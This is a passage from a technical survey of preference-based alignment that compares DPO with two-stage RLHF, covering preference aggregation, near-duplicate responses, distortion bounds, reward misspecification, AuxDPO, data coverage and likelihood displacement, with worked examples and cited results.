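The same labels can also fit average reward differences of very different sizes. If 60% of labels favour A over B, two annotators might each prefer A with probability 60%, which gives an average reward difference of 0.41. Or one might choose A 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, which gives differences of 6.91 and −1.38 and an average of 2.76. As the first probability approaches 100% and the second falls to keep the labels at 60%, the average grows without limit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that any algorithm's error in estimating average reward can be arbitrarily large, even with only two annotators and two responses.

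Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which two labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. A complete correction is possible if someone from every group labels each pair and training uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. The odds that all groups prefer A rather than all prefer B are the product of the groups' separate odds, so the logarithm of these odds is the sum of the groups' reward differences. For equally large groups, dividing this sum by the number of groups gives the average difference. In the Llama experiment, training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. This approach wastes data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of the same general form that recovers the best policy must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree.

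### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write several versions of the same answer. Each version adds to that answer's share of the sampling distribution, which changes the average win rate of the other answers. Voting theorists call such near-copies *clones*, and say that a voting rule fails *independence of clones* if adding them can change its result.

If the short answer and the two long ones from the earlier example are equally likely to appear in a comparison, response 2, the correct long answer, ranks first. If we add two paraphrases of response 2 and sample all five texts equally, the share of response 3 falls to 20%, below the 25% threshold, and the short answer ranks first. Response 2 loses first place because it was duplicated, even though the annotators' preferences stayed the same.

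Here the scores change because the pooled preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry. In the red bus/blue bus problem, by contrast, copies take probability from other options even when every score is right.

Procaccia and colleagues call a reward-learning algorithm *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and leaves all other rewards nearly unchanged. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense, even when people value similar responses similarly and the data reproduce every preference probability exactly.

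In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. They trained a reward model on each of two datasets, one of which contained extra near-duplicates. Descriptions about romance received the highest average reward without the duplicates, but descriptions about art overtook them when the duplicates were included. Adding the duplicates changed the results little when the fit gave less weight to responses with many near neighbours.

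Each text appeared in only one comparison, as in real preference data, so clones can matter even when no text is repeated exactly. Procaccia and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, and that a model's ordinary answers to such a prompt might not separate so clearly by topic.

### How much utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how bad the result can be for users on average. In its model, each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(s · [u(x) − u(y)]), where s sets how strongly differences in utility affect choices. At s = 4.6, a user picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 1% of the time.

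The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is measured with unlimited data, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means users may get half the attainable average utility. A policy is allowed if it is within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, a limit that plays the same role as DPO's penalty.

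Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. To see why, let s = 4.6 and suppose that 4.5% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value a at 0 and everything else at 0.02. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every comparison is a coin toss. Response a gives an average utility of 0.045 and any other response 0.019, a ratio of about 2.3, but the labels contain no trace of the difference.

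Nash learning seeks a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. It achieves the lowest possible distortion however developers choose the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. DPO's guarantee is weaker. With no limit on how far the policy may move, DPO's distortion is at most the square of the formula above and, for large s, at least about s, which is roughly twice the optimum.

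| Sharpness s | Chance of picking a worthless response over a perfect one | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for DPO without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 9.2 | 0.01% | 4.6 | 21 |

A KL limit makes DPO's worst case much worse, and the distortion can grow exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses. Nearly all comparisons involve response c, which most users like best but the reference policy almost never writes. The limit keeps c rare, so the trained policy must mostly produce either a, which most users value slightly, or b, which only a tiny minority values. Both usually lose to c, but the minority prefers b so consistently that b wins slightly more often than a, and DPO favors b. With s = 10 and a minority of one user in 5,000, a is worth 500 times as much as b on average.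 DPO makes this mistake only if c accounts for more than 99.99% of the sampling distribution. At s = 4.6, a similar construction needs a share above 99% and gives a distortion of about six.

The loss has no upper bound at any sharpness if the two responses in a pair are *correlated*, meaning that which response appears affects which opponent it meets. A preference cycle is enough to produce such a case. Suppose three equally large groups value responses X, Y and Z as follows:

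| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

All three have an average utility of 0.5, but with s = 4.6, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 61%. Copies of these responses can form a chain in which annotators compare X almost only with a copy of Z, that copy almost only with a copy of Y, and so on, so that each response usually beats the one before it. Each step adds 0.44 to the fitted score, although average utility never changes. After four steps, annotators compare the final response with W, a response that is worthless to everyone. W loses 80% of the time, which subtracts 1.38, but it still scores 0.39 higher than the original X. If the reference policy writes X and W equally often and almost never writes anything else, DPO at β = 0.1 writes W 98% of the time, and users get about a fiftieth of the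 utility they could have had. A longer chain can make the loss arbitrarily large.

### How likely the worst cases are

The exponential example depends on data about a response that the reference policy hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the sampling distribution equals the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for a form of RLHF that caps the rewards. For a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows in proportion to sB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, distortion is proportional to s, the same rate as for Nash learning.

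That is reassuring for developers who follow the original DPO recipe and draw both responses from the reference policy. It is less reassuring for those who take responses from a pool of other models, because B may then be large. The result also concerns the distribution of single responses, so it does not obviously cover rules that pair the best response with the worst. Those rules make pairs correlated even when every response comes from the reference policy.

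Distortion can be low for a whole population even when some of its members suffer a large loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that many chatbots have some information about their users, from settings or memory, and can give different answers to different people. Their method learns one policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. With one comparison per user, it achieves the optimal distortion bound simultaneously in every group, even when the groups overlap. The amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

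If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, that group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, grouping does not improve the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and measuring utility on held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are well below the theoretical worst case for people who fairly reliably choose the option they prefer, but four coffees are a much simpler set than the possible responses to a prompt.

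### Majorities, averages and other targets

Voting theorists also criticise average win rate for overriding majorities. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people rank blue first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that favouring broadly acceptable options in this way may partly explain why trained models feel like a "safe average", even without explicit safety tuning.

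Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the three supporters of blue pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4.

Whether red is the wrong answer depends on how strongly people feel. If blue's supporters like red almost as much, while the other two detest blue, red has the highest average reward. The complaints that DPO ignores minorities with strong preferences and that it overrides majorities can therefore require opposite corrections.

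In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic tests of a voting rule. They answer that developers usually collect only one label per pair. If every pair has exactly one label, a response's average win rate depends only on how many other responses it beat, so a response that won all its comparisons must receive the highest reward. This amounts to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by their number of majority victories and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. For pairs with several labels, they propose replacing the labels with the majority verdict, which has the same effect.

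The guarantee concerns majorities among the labels, which can differ from majorities among people. In the example of short and long answers, 60% of people prefer response 1 to each of the others. With one independent label per pair, response 1 wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, as often as response 2 does. A network trained on many similar pairs also tends to average their labels, which approximately recovers the original preference probabilities. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labelling. Majority verdicts also have a drawback for DPO, because they make every preference unanimous and so leave a response that beats all others with no finite optimal score.

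There are also arguments for maximising average reward. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify maximising average utility, but notes that the relevant theorem concerns utilities over lotteries, whereas its own are over definite outcomes. Shirali and colleagues start from the fact that different rewards can fit the same preferences. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ordering whichever of these rewards are used. Weighting each person equally is then the natural choice. But they consider the choice of target a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

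Averaging rewards across annotators also raises a problem of units. In a Bradley-Terry model, the size of a person's reward differences reflects how consistently that person chooses, so someone who always applies a simple rule appears to care far more than someone who labels carelessly. The average therefore gives the consistent person far more influence, whether or not the responses matter more to them. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices respond equally strongly to differences in utility, which presupposes a way to compare one person's benefit with another's.

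## When the model cannot express the true reward

Even if preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the choice of pairs can change what DPO learns. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real network has a fixed number of weights, and changing one alters the probabilities of many responses at once, so the network cannot represent some distributions or the rewards that correspond to them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO does when the true reward is one of these.

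### The closest reward within reach

A reward is *expressible* if some setting of the model's weights has it as its implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO with unlimited labels finds the expressible reward whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness here means the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often that pair is compared, which is the same measure as for preferences that do not fit Bradley-Terry. If the true reward is expressible, the comparison counts make no difference, and DPO finds the same policy as RLHF.

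### A policy with one adjustable number

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight t and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It starts from t = 0, where all three are equally likely. Its implicit rewards are βt, −βt and 0, up to a constant, so response 3 always lies between the other two. No value of t gives the true order, which has response 2 first and response 3 last.

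Each pair, taken alone, leads to a different t. The table shows the results for β = 10.

| Compared pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | t | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | βt | 0.1 | 1.97 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 2βt | −0.05 | 2.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −βt | −0.2 | 2.07 |

If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 dominate the data, DPO sets t to about 0.1, and the policy produces the three responses 37%, 30% and 33% of the time. The best response loses probability, the second-best gains it, and expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. If comparisons of 1 and 2 dominate, t is about −0.05 and expected reward rises to about 2.02. In both cases the labels are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry, and the optimisation is exact. The starting policy gives every response a probability of one third, so poor coverage doesn't explain the fall in reward either.

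The slope of the loss at t = 0 shows how lopsided the data must be. DPO moves in the wrong direction when

n(1, 3) > 2 n(1, 2) + 1.65 n(2, 3),

where n(i, j) is the number of comparisons between responses i and j.

The reversal happens only if comparisons of 1 and 3 make up more than 65% of the data, assuming the other two pairs are equally common. If the two responses in each pair are sampled independently, and responses 1 and 3 are equally likely, this means response 2 must have a probability below 12%. Drawing both responses from the starting policy, as in the original DPO recipe, gives a t of about −0.04, which is the right direction. The example is therefore more worrying for developers who take responses from other models or select particular pairs.

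### Why two-stage RLHF avoids the reversal

The second stage of RLHF can choose any policy that the network can represent, including the starting policy, whose KL penalty is zero. The best policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty must therefore be at least as high as the starting policy's expected reward. Since the penalty is never negative, the best policy's expected reward cannot be lower than the starting policy's. In the example with β = 10, the best t is about −0.05, whichever pairs the annotators compared.

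Gopalan and colleagues also show that when the policy stays close to its starting point, RLHF in effect finds the expressible reward with the smallest squared distance from the true reward, weighting each response by its probability under the reference policy. DPO uses the comparison counts as weights instead. The two fits are nearly the same if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy and reward differences are small, because the KL divergence for each pair is then roughly proportional to the squared error in the reward difference.

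All of this assumes that the first stage of RLHF has learned the true reward. If the reward model, like the policy, could express only rewards of the form (s, −s, 0), it would learn (1, −1, 0) from data dominated by comparisons of 1 and 3. RLHF would then set t to 0.1, as DPO does. RLHF's advantage therefore depends on its reward model being more flexible than the policy's implicit reward.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives rates for this condition. For misspecification of size γ, DPO falls short by at least an amount proportional to γ, while RLHF with a sufficiently wide reward model falls short by at most an amount proportional to γ². At γ = 0.08, γ² is roughly 0.006. If the reward model is too narrow, both methods degrade at comparable rates. The result assumes that some available reward model comes within order γ² of the true reward, so much of RLHF's advantage comes from this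 assumption. Developers often build the reward model from a language model much like the policy, and it is unclear how much more flexible than the policy such a reward model is.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each training response. The loss then uses the difference in implicit reward plus δ(chosen) − δ(rejected). Training adjusts the weights and the δ values together, but the trained model uses only the weights.

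Without a restriction, the δ values could explain every label and leave the policy where it started. AuxDPO therefore lets them absorb only patterns that a small change in the weights cannot produce. Formally, the average of δ(y) ∇ log π_ref(y) over responses drawn from the reference policy must be zero. In the example, this forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ, so the true rewards can be split in only one way, apart from a constant:

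(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

The weights account for the first part, which gives t = −0.05 at β = 10, and the δ values account for the second. The counts no longer matter, as long as the comparisons link all three responses. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, AuxDPO reaches the RLHF policy to within an arbitrarily small error when β is large enough.

They simulated the example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five comparisons of each remaining pair. Their figures correspond to β = 1. DPO moved to t = 0.40, where the expected reward is 1.90, and AuxDPO moved to t = −0.50, where it is 2.20. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached an expected reward of 2.17 and AuxDPO reached 2.20 again.

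They also fine-tuned all the weights of three language models and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The next table shows the percentage change in ranking accuracy after training on UltraFeedback, relative to the model before preference training.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
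|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.3 | 22.2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO scored 6 to 11 points higher than DPO when both were trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. IPO beat AuxDPO in one case, when Llama 3.2 1B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

Ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of what a model writes, so the results for generated answers are more useful. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also used more memory, about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

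These gains do not establish that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. In the theory's favour, Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, where the policy is least flexible. But the advantage persisted when they trained every weight, which is harder to explain. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, and the UltraFeedback version they describe has about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 responses. With so many more weights than responses, the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 exactly satisfies the restriction on the training data, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO.

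The large-model version of AuxDPO replaces the exact restriction with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps δ away from zero. The gains may come from this looser constraint on δ, for example if the δ values absorb noisy labels. The language-model tests also compare AuxDPO only with DPO and two DPO variants, not with two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to imitate.

### A disputed condition for equivalence

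Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition, which concerns the reference policy. They state that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

log [π_ref(chosen | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] > −(reward difference)/β.

This condition holds exactly when the RLHF-optimal policy is more likely to generate the chosen response than the rejected one. It fails when the reference policy gives the rejected response so much more probability than the chosen one that the reward difference cannot offset it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, it failed on 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset based on UltraFeedback. The reward difference divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47.

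When the condition fails, a policy can give the chosen response a higher probability relative to the rejected one than the reference policy did, and still generate the rejected one more often. Yang and colleagues call the set of such policies the *undesirable solution space*. They show that the gradient weakens as a policy moves through this space towards the correct ranking. If the reference log-ratio is −47 and β is 0.1, the weight on the pair's gradient drops from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely.

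Such slow progress is a real problem, but it doesn't mean that DPO and RLHF have different optima. In the earlier case, 60% of annotators prefer A, the reference policy writes A 1% of the time, and β is 0.1. The condition fails, but both methods have the same optimum, where the policy writes A 37% of the time. Yang and colleagues note in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds whether or not their condition does.

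The proof that the condition is necessary considers only labels that favour the chosen response, so the DPO loss keeps falling as that response becomes more likely. If the labels occur in Bradley-Terry proportions, some favour the other response, and the loss reaches its minimum at the RLHF optimum. If all the labels favour one response, DPO has no finite optimum, even for pairs that satisfy the condition. The condition therefore determines whether the optimum that DPO and RLHF share ranks the preferred response first, and it does not depend on whether the network's capacity is limited.

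Yang and colleagues also tested DPO from damaged reference policies, which they made by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The condition then failed on 53 to 60% of pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15 to 17%, compared with 24 to 28% for their own method, which requires a larger lead for the chosen response. A bad reference policy hurts DPO, but they report no RLHF runs from the same starting points, and RLHF's KL penalty would also hold the policy close to the bad reference.

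### Large networks and small penalties

No network can express every reward, since the possible responses vastly outnumber even a trillion weights. The error that matters is the error on responses that people compare or that the model is likely to write. The theory of Wills and colleagues suggests that this error should shrink as networks get larger.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) reach a similar conclusion for losses that require the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. The error due to capacity vanishes if a network can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores without limit, but an error remains if something caps the score differences below the margin. They argue that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, restricts score differences in this way.

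Qwen2.5-7B trained with DPO reached the target margin on 58.0% of test pairs. This is weak evidence of limited capacity, because a model can also miss the margin if it generalises poorly or training stops early. The ability to produce large score differences is also not enough to express the true reward. The policy with one weight can make these differences arbitrarily large, but it can never put the three responses in the right order. The number of independent ways training can change the scores matters more, so the failure is most plausible for small models and for methods that train few weights.

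The analysis by Gopalan and colleagues is also limited by an approximation. The projection holds for any β, but their other general results treat the curved set of expressible rewards as flat around the starting policy. This is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the trained policy close to the starting one. They do not give a threshold, and developers often set β as low as 0.1.

In the three-response example, the expressible rewards lie exactly on a line, so we can calculate the result for any β. The table gives expected rewards, starting from 2.

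| β | DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | AuxDPO | Exact RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.97 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 2.20 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

The reversal also occurs at small β. At β = 0.1, DPO's expected reward is almost back to its starting value, but only because the policy produces the second-best response nearly all the time, while RLHF would produce the best one. AuxDPO moves t in the right direction, but at β = 1 only about half as far as RLHF does. In a real network, the gradients also change during training, so a restriction on δ calculated at the starting policy may no longer separate what the weights can express from what they cannot.

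## Responses that the data does not compare

The analysis so far has mostly assumed unlimited labels and some chance that any response appears in a comparison. A real dataset contains only a few of the possible responses to each prompt, usually with one label per pair. The loss doesn't directly control the probability of responses outside these pairs, so training can raise it without support from the data. A single label also makes an uncertain preference look unanimous, so training can increase the ratio between the two responses' probabilities without limit. Both errors can occur even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

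### Probability that the loss does not control

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Annotators compare only A and B, and 60% prefer A. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, the DPO loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of A against B by about 58. The loss has no term for C, so two policies with the same odds of A against B have the same loss, even if one writes C 1% of the time and the other writes it 90% of the time.

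How training changes C's probability depends on the model. In the simplest kind of model, each response has its own adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Training raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. The table shows the result for a reference policy that strongly favours B.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
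| Reference policy | 1% | 90% | 9% | 0.693 |
| After DPO | 27% | 42% | 32% | 0.673 |
| RLHF optimum if C is exactly as good as B | 37% | 57% | 6% | 0.673 |

C's share more than triples because B loses far more probability than A gains. If C is worse than B, its correct share is even lower than 6%. Reference policies often favour one response heavily, and if this one had favoured A instead of B, C's share would have fallen.

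Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe the general case in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all compared responses by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use this freedom to argue that DPO allows policies that two-stage RLHF rules out. In their example, the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and a third zero probability. Every label favours the first response over the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% probability and the third 90% minimises the DPO loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because RLHF's optimal policy multiplies each reference probability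 by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at zero.

The example depends on that zero, but language models normally give every response at least a tiny probability. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss is then also the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, which fits the labels equally well. RLHF's advantage must therefore come from a reward model that scores uncompared responses sensibly, or at least does not give them enormous scores. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, the separate reward model overrated some uncompared responses too. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's explicit KL penalty kept the overrated responses rare.

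### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure *coverage*, the extent to which the compared responses include those that the trained policy may produce. They assume that the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy and use the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). *Global coverage* means that a single constant bounds this ratio for every response and every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

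Suppose the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on responses drawn from the reference policy. For DPO, the shortfall in the objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) is at most proportional to the global constant times √ε. The bound for RLHF uses the local constant instead, which is never larger than the global one.

RLHF needs less coverage because its reward model has bounded output. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the average rewards of two policies differ by at most 2R. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on the KL-penalized objective, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. DPO has no such bound, because its implicit reward is the logarithm of a probability ratio and can take any value.

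Their counterexample for DPO also shows why a small β is risky. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by the same small amount e on every compared response. The differences between rewards are still right, so the loss does not change. But the probability of every compared response shrinks by a factor of exp(−e/β), and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 moves about 10% of their probability, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. If the reference policy gives zero probability to the responses that receive it, the KL divergence is infinite.

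These conditions help more in explaining why DPO lacks a guarantee than in predicting how often it fails. If a policy may put all its probability on any single response, the global constant must be at least the number of possible responses, so it is large for any dataset. The local condition is also not very informative at common settings. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it has to cover policies with a KL divergence of up to 20 from the reference policy. A policy at that limit typically gives its responses hundreds of millions of times the probability that the reference policy does.

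In a more direct test, Song and colleagues kept DPO's preference pairs and added a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the model being trained. On summaries of forum posts, this raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. The preference labels were the same with and without the penalty, so part of DPO's weakness probably lay in responses outside the pairs.

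### When the preferred response loses probability

Training often lowers the probability of the chosen response, an effect called *likelihood displacement*. The loss can still decrease as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster, but that alone does not explain why the effect is so common.

One cause is arithmetic. If the chosen responses are distributed like samples from the reference policy, then

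average of log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which is never positive. As soon as training changes the policy, the average log-probability of the chosen responses must fall. Developers who first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue, come close to this case. Song and colleagues object that the reference policy more often supplies both responses in a pair. The equation then applies to chosen and rejected responses pooled together, so the chosen ones may rise.

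The other cause is that responses share weights. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model gives responses 1, 2 and 3 the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and computes each log-probability, up to a constant, as a weighted sum of the two features. The log-probability of response 2 is therefore always halfway between those of the other two. Suppose each response starts with a probability of one third, annotators compare only 1 and 2, and 60% prefer 2. The model can raise 2 above 1 only by shifting weight to the second feature, which raises response 3 even more. At the DPO optimum with β = 0.1, the probability of the preferred response falls from 33% to 1.7%, and that of response 3, which nobody compared, rises to 98%.

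If response 3 is better because people value the second feature, this generalisation is useful. Song and colleagues stress that it allows DPO to find responses better than any in the data. If response 3 is bad, the same update makes the model worse, but the training loss is the same in both cases.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that DPO can move probability from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning, and that training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can therefore make it less safe. The danger is greatest when the chosen and rejected responses are similar. Their shared features cancel out, so the update follows only the difference between them, and a third response may lie further in that direction than either. For example, if annotators prefer a gentle refusal to a curt one, an update towards gentleness might also favour compliance.

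The paper derives a *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score, which uses the model's internal representations of the two responses to identify the pairs that contribute most to displacement. In its experiments, removing pairs with a high length-normalised score prevented the loss of safety. Developers who pair the best response with one that is nearly as good should therefore check whether the two are also nearly identical.

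Kim and colleagues compared one gradient step on a single pair with one on the whole dataset. After the single-pair step, the chosen response and a response similar in meaning to it became more probable, the rejected response became less probable, and the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. After the whole-dataset step, many chosen responses became less probable. This is probably because each pair's update also affects similar responses in other pairs, and the combined effect of those other updates on a response can outweigh the effect of its own pair's update.

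They also prove that a gradient step raises a response's probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, lowers it if it wins fewer, and leaves it unchanged if the response is absent from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a similar theorem. The theorem describes how a response's own comparisons affect its probability, but it leaves out shared weights and the requirement that probabilities sum to one. In the first table of this section, C's probability rose from 9% to 32% although C appeared in no comparison.

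### One label looks like certainty

The second failure affects responses that are in the data. At the optimum for a single pair, DPO changes the log-odds of A against B by

log [p/(1 − p)] / β,

where p is the share of labels that favour A. For p = 80% the change is 1.39/β, and for p = 99% it is 4.6/β. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain, until unanimous labels make the gap infinite and the penalty has no effect at all.

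With little data, the labels for a pair normally all favor the same response. If 80% of annotators would prefer response A, a single label still gives an observed preference of 100%, and one time in five it favors the wrong response. Three annotators would all agree 52% of the time, and ten would all agree 11% of the time. When the labels all favor A, the optimal policy for those labels never writes the other response, although a fifth of annotators would prefer it.

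Two-stage RLHF starts from the same labels, and a reward model that fitted them perfectly would also have infinite reward gaps. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because regularisation makes the reward model underfit. If the reward gap stops at 3, for instance, RLHF with β = 1 multiplies the odds by only about 20. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. IPO avoids the problem by giving every pair a finite target.

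Stopping DPO early also keeps the gaps finite, but it is hard to decide when to stop. On a pair with one label, the predicted preference reaches 80% when the loss falls to 0.22, and 99% when it falls to 0.01. The first prediction is right for some pairs and the second for others, but their labels look the same, and training stops for all pairs at once.

Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking the loss or accuracy on held-out pairs, but recent experiments suggest this is unreliable. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models on UltraFeedback in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs, then dropped sharply, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF in *Ultra-DPO*.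 As the policy moved away from the reference policy, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while the win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell.

Both failures together would explain the mismatch. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they can show overconfidence about that kind of response, but not whether the policy has begun to write a different kind. To find that out, developers have to sample from the policy and judge what it writes.

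Shared weights cause displacement, but they also help with the single-label problem because the network doesn't fit each pair in isolation. If 100 pairs each set a polite answer against a blunt one and 80 labels favour politeness, the other 20 limit how far the network can raise the reward for politeness. The fitted reward gap tends towards log 4, the right value for an 80% preference, even though each pair has only one label.

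This protection lasts only while the network relies on what the pairs have in common. A large model has far more weights than a typical dataset has pairs, so with enough passes over the data it can learn the peculiarities of each pair and fit every label. This is probably one reason many recipes use a single pass. Song and colleagues ran an experiment with five passes over the summary data and found that the KL divergence of a DPO policy grew well beyond that of the version with an added penalty on its own samples.

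### Is the chosen or the rejected response more important?

A developer with a limited budget can improve the chosen responses, find more informative rejected ones, or draw both from a more suitable source. Pan and colleagues tested the first two options on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had only had supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

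| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

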